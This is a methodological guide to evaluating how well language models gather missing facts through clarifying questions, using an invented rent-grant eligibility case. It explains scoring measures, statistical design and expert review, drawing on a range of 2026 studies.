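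Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reran the test on newer models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* and tried removing those earlier answers. Giving the information piece by piece lowered scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193 for the much older GPT-4o, so the loss is smaller in the newer models but remains. They then replayed each conversation with the same user messages, replaced every model reply before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again.

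Scores rose by only 0.027 on average, but there were large changes in both directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on tool-use tasks but fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, perhaps because an early draft of a program is often worth keeping. Among tasks marked either right or wrong, 51% of the failures became successes and 15% of the successes became failures, though some of these results would have changed in any rerun. A model's earlier replies can clearly mislead it, but deleting them all does not solve the problem.

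(A tester can't copy this experiment directly for the rent grant. If "Do you have a dependent child?" becomes "Acknowledged", the tenant's "No" means nothing.)

#### Why this is not a test of asking

Models in these tests often ask questions. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, a 2026 version of the test in which models can also look up documents, 40.7% of model turns were requests for clarification and 44.2% were attempts at an answer. But, as in Laban and Hayashi's test, the model receives the facts whether or not it asks for them.

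A model with a low score may therefore be excellent at working out what to ask, and one that writes "Go on" until the user has finished could get everything right. In Ask2Decide, by contrast, most of the early failures came from missing facts.

#### Holding on to an answer

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the model all the facts of a medical question at the start and introduces only the possible answers gradually. The model first chooses between the right answer and a wrong one. At each later turn, the user suggests another wrong answer, which the model can reject or adopt. It passes only if it keeps the right answer to the end.

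Of 17 models, 14 did worse this way than with all the options at once on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions, and 16 did worse on a set from Indian entrance exams. Some of the decline comes from the scoring, which requires a model to be right at every turn and gives it no chance to correct a mistake. If a model has an independent 95% chance of being right at each of three turns, it will get all three right only 86% of the time.

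Accuracy falls further when the right answer is "none of the above". On MedQA, it fell by an average of 32.4 percentage points in those cases, compared with 16.4 when the model was defending a correct diagnosis. GPT-5.2, one of the newest models in the study, lost only 2.3 points defending diagnoses on difficult cases from the *JAMA* journals but 29.5 points defending "none of the above". When models gave up that answer, they often adopted right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate.

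This matters for elicitation because a model that doesn't yet have enough facts is in a similar position. It has to keep answering that it can't decide yet while the tenant suggests the answer is surely no. But "none of the above" is a different answer from "I need to know more", and Guo and colleagues gave the models nothing to ask about.

#### Following the model's belief from turn to turn

A wrong final answer doesn't reveal when the model went wrong. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, ask the model for probabilities after every new piece of evidence and, where they can, compare these with the correct ones. In their simplest task, the model sees a coin tossed 100 times and predicts each next toss. If every bias of the coin is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads after $t$ tosses with $n$ heads is

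$$\frac{1+n}{2+t}.$$

After two heads in eight tosses, for example, the correct prediction is 0.3. The seven open models tested, from two older families, mostly adjusted their predictions in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Small models stayed too close to 0.5, and large ones often became far too certain. Small models' predictions also differed noticeably depending on whether the tosses arrived one per turn or all in a single prompt. This difference was smaller in larger models, but they were still overconfident.

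Samanta and colleagues also found that inferring the hidden quantity correctly doesn't guarantee a good decision. Larger models were better at working out what type of viewer had produced a series of film ratings, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions of the viewer's next rating. In a medical task, models judged urgency less well when they took part in the conversation than when they only read the same evidence.

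The method also works for the rent grant. If each condition holds half the time, independently, the probability that a tenant qualifies is 3/8 at the start. For tenant C it rises to 3/4 after the low income, falls to 1/2 after the short residence, and reaches 1 after the child. A model that gives 5% after the short residence has ruled the tenant out before asking about a child, even if its reply seems to leave the question open. The tester should ask for the probability in a copy of the conversation, because asking in the real one could prompt the model to consider what is missing.

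### One transcript, several models

A summary shows whether a model can use its own facts in a more convenient form, but not whether another model would have done better with the same conversation. Finding that out requires several models to decide from the same finished conversation. Huang and colleagues did this with games of twenty questions, in which a model asks yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden animal, place, food or object. The stronger models named the target more reliably.

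This helps explain another of their results. They estimated how much each question could be expected to narrow the possibilities, and found that models with equally informative questions still won at substantially different rates.

For the rent grant, a tester can have each of two models decide cases from the other's transcripts. Suppose that when each model asks its own questions, model A decides 80% of cases correctly and model B 60%. If B scores 80% from A's transcripts, B's weakness is in its questions. If A scores 80% from B's transcripts, B had enough information but used it badly. Most real results will fall between these two. The transcripts should stop before the questioner gives any verdict, even a provisional one, because the second model may copy it.

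Deciding from another model's transcript is also slightly easier in one respect, because the new model isn't influenced by an earlier answer of its own. It is therefore worth including each model's own transcripts in the comparison, presented in the same way as the others.

### Choices to settle before the first run

#### What to tell the model

The prompt in CRAFT-MD told the model to keep asking until it was "100% confident" and listed the subjects to cover. Laban and Hayashi told their models nothing about missing information, reasoning that nobody in ordinary use knows in advance that a request will be incomplete. The two approaches test different abilities, because a model told to ask doesn't need to notice that anything is missing, and a list of subjects partly decides what the model asks about.

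For a chatbot that the public will use, the main score should come from the plain version of the prompt, which gives the grant rule and the model's role as an adviser but no advice about asking. A second set of runs can add one sentence, such as "Ask whatever you need to know before you decide." If accuracy then rises sharply, the model can ask but usually doesn't unless told to. If accuracy barely changes, the problem is more likely to be which questions the model asks or how it uses the replies. The tester has to give every model the same version in each set of runs.

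#### When the conversation ends

Johri and colleagues ended a conversation when the model gave a final diagnosis or wrote a message without a question mark. The second rule is risky because a request such as "Tell me more about the pain." would end the conversation. It is safer to have the model begin its verdict with fixed words, such as "Final decision", and to let the tenant reply to everything else.

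Conversations also need a turn limit, or a model that keeps asking questions will never finish. Huang and colleagues limited most of their conversations to ten turns, for problems with up to four missing facts, and found that this made no significant difference to whether models obtained enough information. Ten turns should therefore be ample for the rent grant's five hidden facts. When a model reaches the limit, the tester can ask it to decide immediately and report how often the limit was reached.

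A limit on questions per turn needs more care. In Huang and colleagues' logic and gene-regulation problems, models often obtained more of the facts they needed when they spread the same number of questions over more turns, presumably because each reply could guide the next question. But in arithmetic problems, forcing them to ask for one value at a time often made them stop early and guess. Unless the product itself has such a limit, it seems best to let the model decide how to group its questions.

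#### Which decision counts

Laban and Hayashi end a run as soon as the model gives a correct answer, so a model can try again after each new piece of information. This is lenient when the answer is a program or a database query, but it would ruin a yes-or-no test, because a model could pass by saying yes and later saying no. The score should come from the model's first final decision, before the tenant, the grader or anyone else reacts to it. Even "Are you sure?" gives the answer away if the tenant asks it only after wrong verdicts.

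Models often give a tentative answer while still asking for facts, as in "You may well qualify, but how much do you earn?" The tester should log this as a provisional decision, not a final one. If provisional decisions are frequent and the final ones tend to repeat them, the model may be settling on an answer too early.

### How many runs, and how sure to be

The same model can ask tenant C about the child on Monday and forget on Tuesday. Laban and Hayashi ran every task ten times per condition and measured this variation as the gap between a model's good and bad runs,

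$$U = P_{90} - P_{10},$$

where $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles of its scores on one task. When tasks arrived in pieces, the 90th percentile fell by 16% on average, while the gap more than doubled. So most of the damage was to consistency: the models could still do many of the tasks, but not every time.

This measure suits scores on a continuous scale better than verdicts. If a model is right in anywhere from two to eight of ten runs, its 90th percentile is 100 and its 10th is 0, so $U$ is 100 in every case. For the rent grant, the number of correct runs out of ten is more informative.

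Repeats are still needed at temperature zero, the least random setting, because one different word early in a conversation can change everything after it. With both the model and the simulated user at zero, the gap for GPT-4o was still about 30 points, compared with 3 when it had the whole task in one message.

#### New cases are worth more than repeats

Repeats can't replace cases, though. Johri and colleagues ran each of their 2,000 vignettes five times, for 10,000 conversations per model. Their 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's accuracy in conversation runs from 0.609 to 0.645. If all 10,000 conversations had been independent, it would have been only about half as wide, from 0.618 to 0.636. But five conversations about the same patient tend to succeed or fail together, and the wider interval correctly allows for this. (The intervals printed for the free-response scores are unusable.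 They are copies of the multiple-choice ones and don't even contain the scores beside them.)

For $n$ cases with $m$ runs each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{B}{n} + \frac{W}{nm},$$

where $B$ is the variance between cases, because some are harder than others, and $W$ is the average variance between runs of the same case. More runs reduce only the part with $W$. Working back from the published interval gives roughly 0.15 for $B$ and 0.08 for $W$. With one run per vignette, the margin of error would have been about 0.021 either way. Five runs reduced it to 0.018, and even a thousand would have left it at about 0.017. With 10,000 different vignettes and one run of each, it would have been about 0.009.

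A team that can write more good cases should therefore do that first. Three to five runs per case are still useful for checking whether a failure recurs or happened by chance.

#### Comparing case by case

Since every condition uses the same cases, the tester should subtract scores within each case before averaging. Suppose a model is right on 160 of 200 cases with full information and on 120 in conversation, a loss of 20 percentage points. If the two sets of results came from different cases, the margin of error on this loss would be about 9 points either way. If they came from the same cases, and the model got 44 right only with full information and 4 right only in conversation, the margin would be about 6 points, because differences in difficulty between cases largely cancel out. The tester should also subtract scores within each case when comparing two models on the same cases.

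The paired bootstrap, which both Johri and colleagues and Li, Li and colleagues used, is a simple way to get the interval. A program draws 200 cases at random from the 200, allowing repeats and keeping all the runs of a case together, and computes the average difference. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval.

For the rent grant, the program should keep siblings together too, because a model that never asks about children is likely to treat tenants C and D alike. If there are 50 families of four, the program should draw from the 50 families, not the 200 individual cases.

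## Scoring the questions by calculation

Comparing a model's accuracy across conditions shows how much it drops when the model is missing facts. The tester has to score the conversation itself to find out which questions the model should have asked.

In an invented transcript, a tenant sends the usual rent-grant message. The model asks whether the tenant has a car (yes), what they earn (1,350 a month) and how long they have lived in the flat (five months). It then says the tenant doesn't qualify, without asking whether they have a child. That answer is wrong for tenant C, who has a child, and right by luck for tenant D, who doesn't.

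| Measure | Tenant C | Tenant D |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model ask anything? | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden facts obtained per turn | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coverage of the final answer (F1) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Deciding facts obtained | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Control facts obtained | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Sufficient information at the end | No | No |
| Verdict | Wrong | Right |

### What each measure counts

The ask rate is the share of cases in which the model asks something. Zhang and colleagues look only at the model's first message, and they count a full answer that ends with "do you have any other preferences?" as an answer. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that receive incomplete tasks, counts a request anywhere in the run, even one phrased as an instruction, but ignores rhetorical questions and doubts that appear only in the agent's private reasoning. A model that answers first and asks later can therefore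 have very different ask rates under the two rules.

The ask rate gives full credit for the question about the car. *AM-Bench* also estimates how well agents would do after clarification. It gives every run that contains a request the average result of three runs with the complete task, so a model that asked only about the car would get the same result as one that was told about the child.

The number of facts per turn is

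$$\frac{\text{hidden facts obtained}}{\text{turns spent asking}}.$$

The transcript scores 3/3, although one of its three facts was useless. A model that sent all five questions in one message would score 5. Zhang and colleagues also average this measure only over conversations in which the model asked something. On 250 requests with most of the details removed, Gemini 3.1 Pro obtained 0.80 facts per turn, the same as a model they trained to ask, even though Gemini asked in only 9 of the 250 cases and the trained model asked in 214.

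Coverage compares the final answer with a list of the facts it should reflect. Precision, $P$, is the share of the details in the answer that are on the list, so it falls when the model makes unsupported assumptions. Recall, $R$, is the share of the list that appears in the answer. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

This works well for a restaurant recommendation, which should reflect everything the diner wants, but poorly for a verdict. Suppose the list contains the three deciding facts, and the model tells tenant C, "Your income is low enough, but you've only lived there for five months, so no." Precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. If it correctly tells tenant B, "Your income is too high, so no," the answer uses one of the three facts and F1 is 0.5. Lucky assumptions also earn credit, because a model that tells tenant D "you have no children" has covered that fact whether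 or not it asked.

Tang and colleagues compare two shares. If $O$ is the set of facts the model obtained before its first decision, $F_d$ the deciding facts and $F_c$ the control facts, the shares are

$$\frac{|O \cap F_d|}{|F_d|} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{|O \cap F_c|}{|F_c|}.$$

The transcript scores 2/3 and 1/2. The tester should report both numbers, because the gap between them is zero both for a model that asks about everything and for one that asks nothing. Users sometimes volunteer facts, so Tang and colleagues calculate the shares twice, once with every fact the user disclosed and once with only the facts the model asked about.

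These shares can penalize a model for stopping at the right time. Once tenant B reports an income of 1,900, the verdict is no, and a model is right to stop there even though it has obtained only one of the three deciding facts. The tester should count a deciding fact as missed only if the verdict was still open when the model stopped.

Huang and colleagues check directly whether the model had sufficient information when it stopped. Their measure, final sufficiency, is 1 if it did and 0 otherwise. At the end of the transcript, it is still unknown whether the tenant has a child, and the verdict depends on that, so the score is 0.

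Final sufficiency also misses some failures. A model that asks about everything always scores 1, and so does a model that obtains every fact but misapplies the rule. The score also depends on the replies, since one question is enough to decide tenant B's case but not tenant A's. Huang and colleagues reduce this luck in their logic and gene-regulation problems. Their algorithm chooses a reply that leaves the most outcomes open among those that fit the right answer.

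It is best to report sufficiency and correctness together, which separates lucky guesses from errors in reasoning.

### How much a question can be expected to reveal

Counting facts gives income and residence equal weight, although a high income settles the case and a short residence doesn't. Expected information gain measures how much a question should reduce uncertainty about the verdict. If the tenant qualifies with probability $p$, the uncertainty in bits is

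$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It is 0 when the verdict is certain and 1 when yes and no are equally likely. The expected gain from a question $q$ is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after the reply:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(p) - \sum_a P(a)\,H(p_a),$$

where $P(a)$ is the probability of reply $a$ and $p_a$ is the probability that the tenant qualifies after it.

If each condition holds half the time, independently, three tenants in eight qualify and the uncertainty starts at 0.954 bits. A high income reduces it to zero. A low income raises the probability of qualifying to 3/4, which leaves 0.811 bits. The two replies are equally likely, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.406 bits and the question's expected gain is 0.549. Asking about residence first is much less useful. Half of the long-standing tenants qualify, which leaves 1 bit, and a quarter of the recent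 arrivals do, which leaves 0.811. The average is 0.906, so the expected gain is 0.049.

| Known so far | Uncertainty | Gain from car | Gain from income | Gain from residence | Gain from child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.954 | 0 | 0.549 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Low income | 0.811 | 0 | – | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| Low income, short residence | 1.000 | 0 | – | – | 1.000 |

The question about residence becomes six times as informative once the model knows that income is low. In the transcript, the tenant's reply then raises the uncertainty from 0.811 bits to 1 bit. The question was still good because the other possible reply would have lowered the uncertainty, so testers should score the expected gain, not the actual change. The model stopped asking when its uncertainty was highest and one more question would have removed all of it.

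A reply can be hard to predict and still reveal nothing useful. If half of all tenants have a car, a chatbot can't reliably predict whether a particular tenant has one, but the answer has no bearing on the grant. Rainforth (2026), in *Intelligent Information Gathering with LLMs and Bayesian Experimental Design*, warns against confusing unpredictable answers with informative ones. In a game of twenty questions about celebrities, Mistral Large identified 91% of the celebrities when a program chose its questions by expected gain, and 68% when the program chose the questions with the least predictable answers.

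#### Checking the measure against a person

The rent grant has eight possible states with known probabilities, but an open-ended game has no such list, so Huang and colleagues approximate one. For one version of twenty questions, they start with 405 animals, places, foods and objects, all equally likely. A language model works out how each question applies to each candidate. After every reply, the program greatly lowers the probability of candidates that don't fit, but doesn't rule them out, because some answers may be wrong. It then divides each question's expected gain by the remaining uncertainty, since later questions have less of it to remove.

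To check the measure, they took 200 points from such games and paired the question Qwen3-30B asked with one that GPT-5-mini wrote for the same point. A graduate-level annotator saw the list of candidates and the conversation so far, but not the target, the models' names or the scores, and picked the question that seemed likely to narrow the list more. The annotator chose the question with the higher score in 153 pairs, or 76.5%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement with the scores was 86.5% when the annotator was most confident and about 71% otherwise.

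This is decent support for the measure, but it comes from only one annotator. Without a second, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the measure and how much from questions on which people would also disagree. The annotator also judged only how well a question narrowed the list, not whether a user should have to answer it.

### Bits and consequences

Information gain treats all uncertainty about the verdict as equally important. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, instead value a question by how much it should improve the result for the user. In simplified notation, if $U(y)$ is the user's benefit from outcome $y$, the value of question $q$ is

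$$V(q) = \mathbb{E}_a\!\left[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid a]\right] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)].$$

The first term is the expected benefit of the best choice after hearing the reply, and the second is the expected benefit of the best choice without asking. In the paper's example, a user wants a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask about the food or the wood of the table, and the table matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

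A question can remove less uncertainty than another and still save more. Suppose the losses are still 300 for a qualifying tenant who doesn't apply and 20 for a wasted application, but one tenant in a hundred is barred from the scheme and would be fined 5,000 for applying. Asking whether a tenant is barred removes only 0.007 bits of uncertainty about eligibility, because the answer is nearly always no. But a model that asks nothing advises everyone to apply, so the question saves an average of 50 per tenant. The income question in the original case removes 0.549 bits and saves 10.

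A tester who can quantify the consequences should therefore score questions by value. Expected gain is still useful when only getting the right answer matters, or when people can't agree on how bad a mistake would be.

### What a question costs

Users can lose patience. To simulate this, Pranav M R and colleagues set the probability that a user answers at most $b$ of $B$ possible questions to

$$\left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^{1.5}.$$

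If this holds for the rent grant with $B=5$, a model that asks about income, residence and the child, in that order, has a 75% chance of a reply about the child. If it asks about the car first, the question about the child moves to fourth place and the chance falls to 54%. The researchers chose the exponent by judgment, so these percentages only illustrate how a pointless question can keep the model from learning a deciding fact.

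The number of questions only partly measures the user's effort. In one study's simulated conversations, training the assistant made its questions 22 to 37 words longer on average, even when the number of questions was fixed. A tester should also log how many words the user has to read and write and, if the users are people, how long they take. Longer lists of questions may also contain worse ones. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that, on software tasks, success levelled off as models asked more questions, and users could answer a smaller share of them.

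Clarifying questions may even make people read less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants reported the error in 30% of faulty responses when the model had first asked clarifying questions, and in 38% when it hadn't. They also agreed with the faulty paragraph more often after being asked questions (66% compared with 57%). Each figure comes from 180 responses, so chance could explain much of these differences. If the effect is real, tests with a simulated tenant won't reveal it, because the simulated tenant doesn't read the verdict and decide whether to trust it.

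Some questions are also intrusive. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model trained to ask could collect personal information it doesn't need. They recommend limiting what it may ask for, auditing questions on sensitive subjects and letting users decline. Huang and colleagues treat every question as equally burdensome and list this as a limitation. For the rent grant, asking about savings is more intrusive than asking about a car, though neither fact matters. The tester could add a more sensitive control fact, such as a health condition, and report separately how often models ask about it.

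### Testing for too many questions

The simplest test is to send the model requests that are already complete. Zhang and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-27B, using complete and vague versions of the same 250 requests. With a plain prompt, the model asked questions in response to 2.0% of the vaguest versions and 1.6% of the complete ones. A prompt that encouraged it to ask questions when necessary raised these rates to 47.2% and 42.8%, so the model asked much more often but was hardly better at judging when it needed to.

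A model can also start well and then ask too many questions. Huang and colleagues record whether it keeps asking after it has enough information. Zhao and colleagues report the share of conversations in which the model asks at least one question after the user has supplied everything on the checklist. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with details removed, separately flags repeated questions, questions about information already in the task, and three or more questions that bring little improvement. For the rent grant, tenant B is a good test because any question after the reply about income is unnecessary.

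A tester should report unnecessary questions separately from missed ones. *CLARA* (2026) describes a system that asks for clarification of queries about cancer genomics data. In a test with loosely worded queries, the system asked about every query whose ambiguity changed the result, but also about 13 that needed no clarification. A machine-learning alternative was more accurate and asked far fewer questions, but it missed one query whose result depended on clarification. Which system is better depends on how bad a silently wrong result is compared with an unnecessary question.

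### Putting a price on each question

To combine accuracy and effort in one score, a tester can subtract a penalty $c$ for each question:

$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy} - c \times \text{average number of questions}.$$

The choice of $c$ can change the ranking. The table shows the scores of four invented models under three penalties, again assuming each condition of the grant holds half the time.

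| Model | Accuracy | Questions | $c=0.02$ | $c=0.05$ | $c=0.20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about all five facts | 100% | 5 | 0.900 | 0.750 | 0.000 |
| Starts with income and stops when it has enough | 100% | 1.75 | 0.965 | 0.913 | 0.650 |
| Asks only about income | 87.5% | 1 | 0.855 | 0.825 | 0.675 |
| Asks nothing and says no | 62.5% | 0 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The model that asks about everything beats the one that asks only about income until the penalty reaches 0.031. Above 0.167, asking only about income beats the careful model, and above 0.25, asking nothing is best. Testers should therefore publish accuracy and the number of questions alongside any combined score, and state the range of penalties over which the ranking holds.

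Real models can also identify the user's meaning about equally often but receive very different scores. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives a model one point for identifying what the user meant, then subtracts points for the length of its messages and for faults such as irrelevant or redundant questions. Llama 4 Scout identified the right meaning in 79.5% of conversations and GPT-4.1 in 79.3%, which put them fourth and fifth among 16 models and settings. After the deductions, GPT-4.1 came second with 0.66 and Llama 4 Scout came fourteenth with 0.44. Llama 4 Scout took 2.1 turns on average, and GPT-4.1 took 1.2.

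They also compare each model with a planner that knows the possible meanings and the useful questions. Regret is the planner's score minus the model's. They divide it by the planner's advantage over the best immediate answer, so that easy and hard cases are comparable. A model that matches the planner gets 0, and one that does no better than the best immediate answer gets 1. Llama 4 Scout got 0.97, so by this measure it gained almost nothing by asking questions.

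However, Ta and colleagues penalize all the text a model produces, which is a poor measure of the burden of asking. K2-V2 asked almost no questions and still had a higher average penalty than GPT-4.1. For the rent grant, it is better to penalize each question and report the length of the text separately.

A fixed penalty can also push models towards guessing, because asking a question is riskier early on, when the model knows little about what matters. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) divides the penalty for an irrelevant question by $\kappa^{m}$, where $m$ is the number of relevant facts still missing and $\kappa$ is between 2 and 3, so the penalty grows as the facts come out. If $\kappa=2$, asking about the car at the start of the rent-grant conversation, when three relevant facts are missing, incurs an eighth of the full penalty. This rises to half once the model has learned the income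 and residence and only one fact is missing.

Telling the model about the penalty may not change its behaviour much. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) gave small models multiple-choice science questions and the option of consulting an expert. Even when every request would lose points, Qwen3-4B asked for help with 58.3% of the questions, and two other models did so with 12.3% and 6.9%. Larger models may weigh the penalty better, but a tester shouldn't assume that a model has taken it into account just because the prompt mentions it.

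### Matching questions to facts

All of these measures except the ask rate and F1 need a record of the facts the model asked for or obtained. Ordinary code can keep this record when the model picks questions from a list or names a variable. When the model writes questions in free text, a language model usually has to match each one to the fact sheet, for example by deciding whether "Who lives with you?" counts as asking about a child.

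Such a matcher tends to accept too many questions as matches. Huang and colleagues checked 200 replies from the language model that matches questions to findings in their clinical cases. They judged 7% to be clear mismatches and another 5% to be borderline. In most of the errors, the model gave credit for a related question, such as one about the type of hair loss when the finding was how long it had lasted. In the rent grant, a matcher might treat "How long is your lease?" as a question about how long the user has lived in the flat.

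The errors may also favor one tested model over another. Clear mismatches made up 5% of the replies to GPT-5 and 9% of those to Qwen3-30B. When the matcher also controls what the user reveals, a false match both inflates the score and gives the tested model a fact it didn't ask for.

Running the matcher twice can miss these errors because it may make the same mistake both times. Huang and colleagues' clinical matchers gave the same reply to the same input 94% to 98% of the time, but this doesn't show how often the replies were correct. Checking only easy questions also overstates a matcher's accuracy. In the game Twenty Questions, GPT-5-mini's replies agreed with two other models on 99.9% of the turns where those two had agreed on a clear yes or no. On 300 questions that included unclear ones, GPT-5-mini agreed with a human annotator about 95% of the time.

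For the rent grant, two people could label a few hundred questions without seeing the matcher's labels. The sample should include equal numbers from each tested model, as well as questions that the matcher left unmatched, or the check can't find facts it overlooked. The tester can then calculate two error rates for each fact: $f$, the share of conversations without a question about the fact in which the matcher wrongly records one, and $m$, the share of conversations with such a question in which it misses it. If the matcher reports that a model asked about the fact in a share $s$ of conversations, the corrected share is

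$$\frac{s-f}{1-f-m}.$$

If $f=5\%$ and $m=10\%$, and the matcher reports that a model asked about a child in 10% of conversations, the corrected figure is about 6%. If it reports 80%, the corrected figure is about 88%. An error rate can therefore account for much of the credit a model gets for a rarely asked question, even if it hardly matters for a common one.

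## Having experts review the transcripts

Even a perfect matcher can only compare a model's questions with the facts the case writer thought to list. Suppose a tenant says they earn 1,350 a month and the model asks whether that is before or after tax. If the sheet has no such entry, the matcher finds no match, but a housing adviser would call it a good question. Experts who read the transcript can give the model credit for it. They can also notice faults that don't change the fact count.

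### What a fact list misses

In a pilot at Johns Hopkins University, *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians and GPT-4o, by then an old model, interview the same simulated psychiatric patients. Each patient had ten background facts, on subjects such as employment, family history and alcohol, and one safety concern, such as a high risk of self-harm. GPT-4o recovered 88.0% of the relevant facts and the clinicians 38.9%. But when GPT-4o had noticed the safety concern, it established the details only 33.3% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the clinicians. Checking transcripts against a list of facts would miss this difference, because "thoughts of self-harm" would count as obtained even if the interviewer never asked whether the patient had a plan, which a psychiatrist would want to know.

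The study is small, with six interviews by clinicians and ten by GPT-4o. The clinicians also filled in their answers from memory, while GPT-4o had the transcript, so forgetting may explain part of the gap in facts. But even with the transcript, GPT-4o more often gave a definite answer on subjects the interview had never raised (56.8%, against 27.8% for the clinicians).

The wording of questions matters too. Shi and colleagues cite a 1987 study with actors as patients, in which doctors drew out only about 55% of the information that experts thought important. Open questions predicted what patients disclosed (a correlation of 0.72) much better than closed questions did (0.37). If a simulated tenant matches questions to entries on a sheet, it answers "You don't have any children, do you?" as readily as "Who lives with you?", so the test itself can't penalise leading questions.

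Some questions are relevant but impossible for the user to answer. *LexPilot* therefore gives credit only for a request that bears on the point in dispute and that the client could answer from the known facts. "Do you meet the residence condition?" would earn no credit, because the tenant hasn't read the rule and so can't answer. Experts should also judge the order of the questions. A doctor who hears about a terrible headache should ask early whether it came on suddenly, but a model that asks this after ten questions about diet and sleep has the same coverage as one that asks it first.

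### A form for the reviewer

The reviewer first marks each question. The examples below come from conversations about the rent grant.

| Mark | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | The decision isn't safe without the answer | "Do you have a dependent child?", after a low income and a short residence |
| Useful | A careful professional might ask it, though the decision could stand without it | "Is that before or after tax?", when the income is far below the limit |
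| Redundant | The answer is already known, or can no longer matter | "How long have you lived there?", after an income of 1,900 |
| Irrelevant | No answer could affect the decision | "Do you have a car?" |
| Badly put | Leading, unclear, unanswerable or several questions tangled together | "You don't have any children, do you?" |

"Badly put" should be a separate checkbox alongside the other four marks, since a question can be both needed and badly put. The reviewer should judge each question by the information the model had been given up to that point.

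The reviewer then answers these questions about the whole transcript:

1. Had the model learned enough to decide?
2. What would you have asked next, if anything?
3. How serious was the worst omission: harmless, able to change the decision, or dangerous?
4. Did the questions come in a sensible order?
5. Was the decision right given what the user had said?
6. Was the decision right given the truth?

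The second question is the most useful because it makes a reviewer who answered "no" to the first say what was missing. It can also reveal gaps in the fact sheet that the pilot run missed.

For the third, it helps to have an expert name the dangerous omissions in each case before anyone runs it. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It used a language model to grade medical answers in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, against criteria that physicians had written for OpenAI's HealthBench. On a general criterion, 93.4% of the answers contained no factually incorrect information. But where physicians had named a specific wrong or harmful claim in advance, 22.2% of the answers made at least one such claim, and some of those had passed the general check. These errors were false or harmful statements rather than omissions, but a general question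 about whether a history was "adequate" could miss specific omissions in the same way.

### Choosing the transcripts and hiding the answer

Having experts read every transcript would take too long and cost too much. Johri and colleagues estimated that a review takes about four minutes per conversation, so reviewing all 10,000 conversations with one model would have taken roughly 650 hours. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, paid the legal experts who checked its automatic judges the equivalent of about \$40 to \$60 an hour.

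The sample should include the same cases for every model, and conversations that ended in right verdicts as well as wrong ones. It makes sense to oversample the failures, as long as the tester corrects for it afterwards. Suppose a model got 340 verdicts right and 60 wrong, and reviewers read 30 of each. They find that the model knew too little in 6 of the 30 right ones and 24 of the 30 wrong ones. That is half of the transcripts they read, but the estimate for all 400 conversations is

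$$\frac{340 \times 0.2 + 60 \times 0.8}{400} = 29\%.$$

Reviewers should not get the transcripts for all four sibling tenants in a row, because by the fourth they will be expecting the question about the child.

#### The model's name

A model's style may identify it to reviewers even after its name is removed from the transcript. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, took unusual care to prevent this. They compared diagnoses and treatment plans from AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations, with those of doctors who saw the same patients. AMIE tended to list more possible diagnoses, so they cut both lists to the same length. A language model rewrote all the plans to one template, and the team checked 270 of the rewritten outputs for changes in meaning. They then asked the reviewers to guess who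 had written what. The guesses were right 59% of the time (95% interval 49% to 69%), which is consistent with chance.

A tester can't rewrite the questions in an elicitation transcript to hide which model wrote them, because the wording is part of what the reviewer judges. The tester can safely remove bold type and bullet points, and can easily ask reviewers to guess the model. If the reviewers guess well, the tester should check whether their marks favour the models they recognised.

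#### The true answer

A reviewer who knows how the case ended will find the decisive question obvious. The invented transcript in which the model never asks about a child is the same for tenants C and D, so the questioning is equally bad in both cases. But a reviewer who has read D's fact sheet and knows that the verdict happens to be right for D may well excuse the bad questioning.

The remedy is to give reviewers the information in stages. The reviewer first reads the conversation up to the verdict, marks the questions and answers the first four items on the form. The reviewer then sees the verdict and answers the fifth item, and finally sees the fact sheet and answers the sixth. Software should lock each stage once the reviewer has moved on. To measure how much hindsight matters, a tester can show one group of reviewers the shared transcript with C's fact sheet and another group the same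 transcript with D's. If the first group marks the questions more harshly on average, the difference comes from knowing the outcome.

*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (November 2026), a study of legal chatbots, instead showed reviewers the researchers' marking criteria and labels beside each transcript. Four attorneys each reviewed ten conversations, from two court cases and five providers, after reading the original court case. Showing the labels suited the attorneys' first task, which was to check whether the researchers had applied their criteria correctly. It would be a poor way to get an independent opinion, since people who can see a label tend to agree with it.

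#### Training and double marking

Before the marking starts, all the reviewers should mark the same ten or so practice transcripts, compare their marks and change the form where it confused them. At least a third of the real transcripts should then go to two reviewers, who work separately and don't know which transcripts are shared. They can settle their disagreements by discussion, or a third reviewer can decide. Either way, the tester has to keep the original marks, because agreement after a discussion doesn't show how reliable one reviewer is alone.

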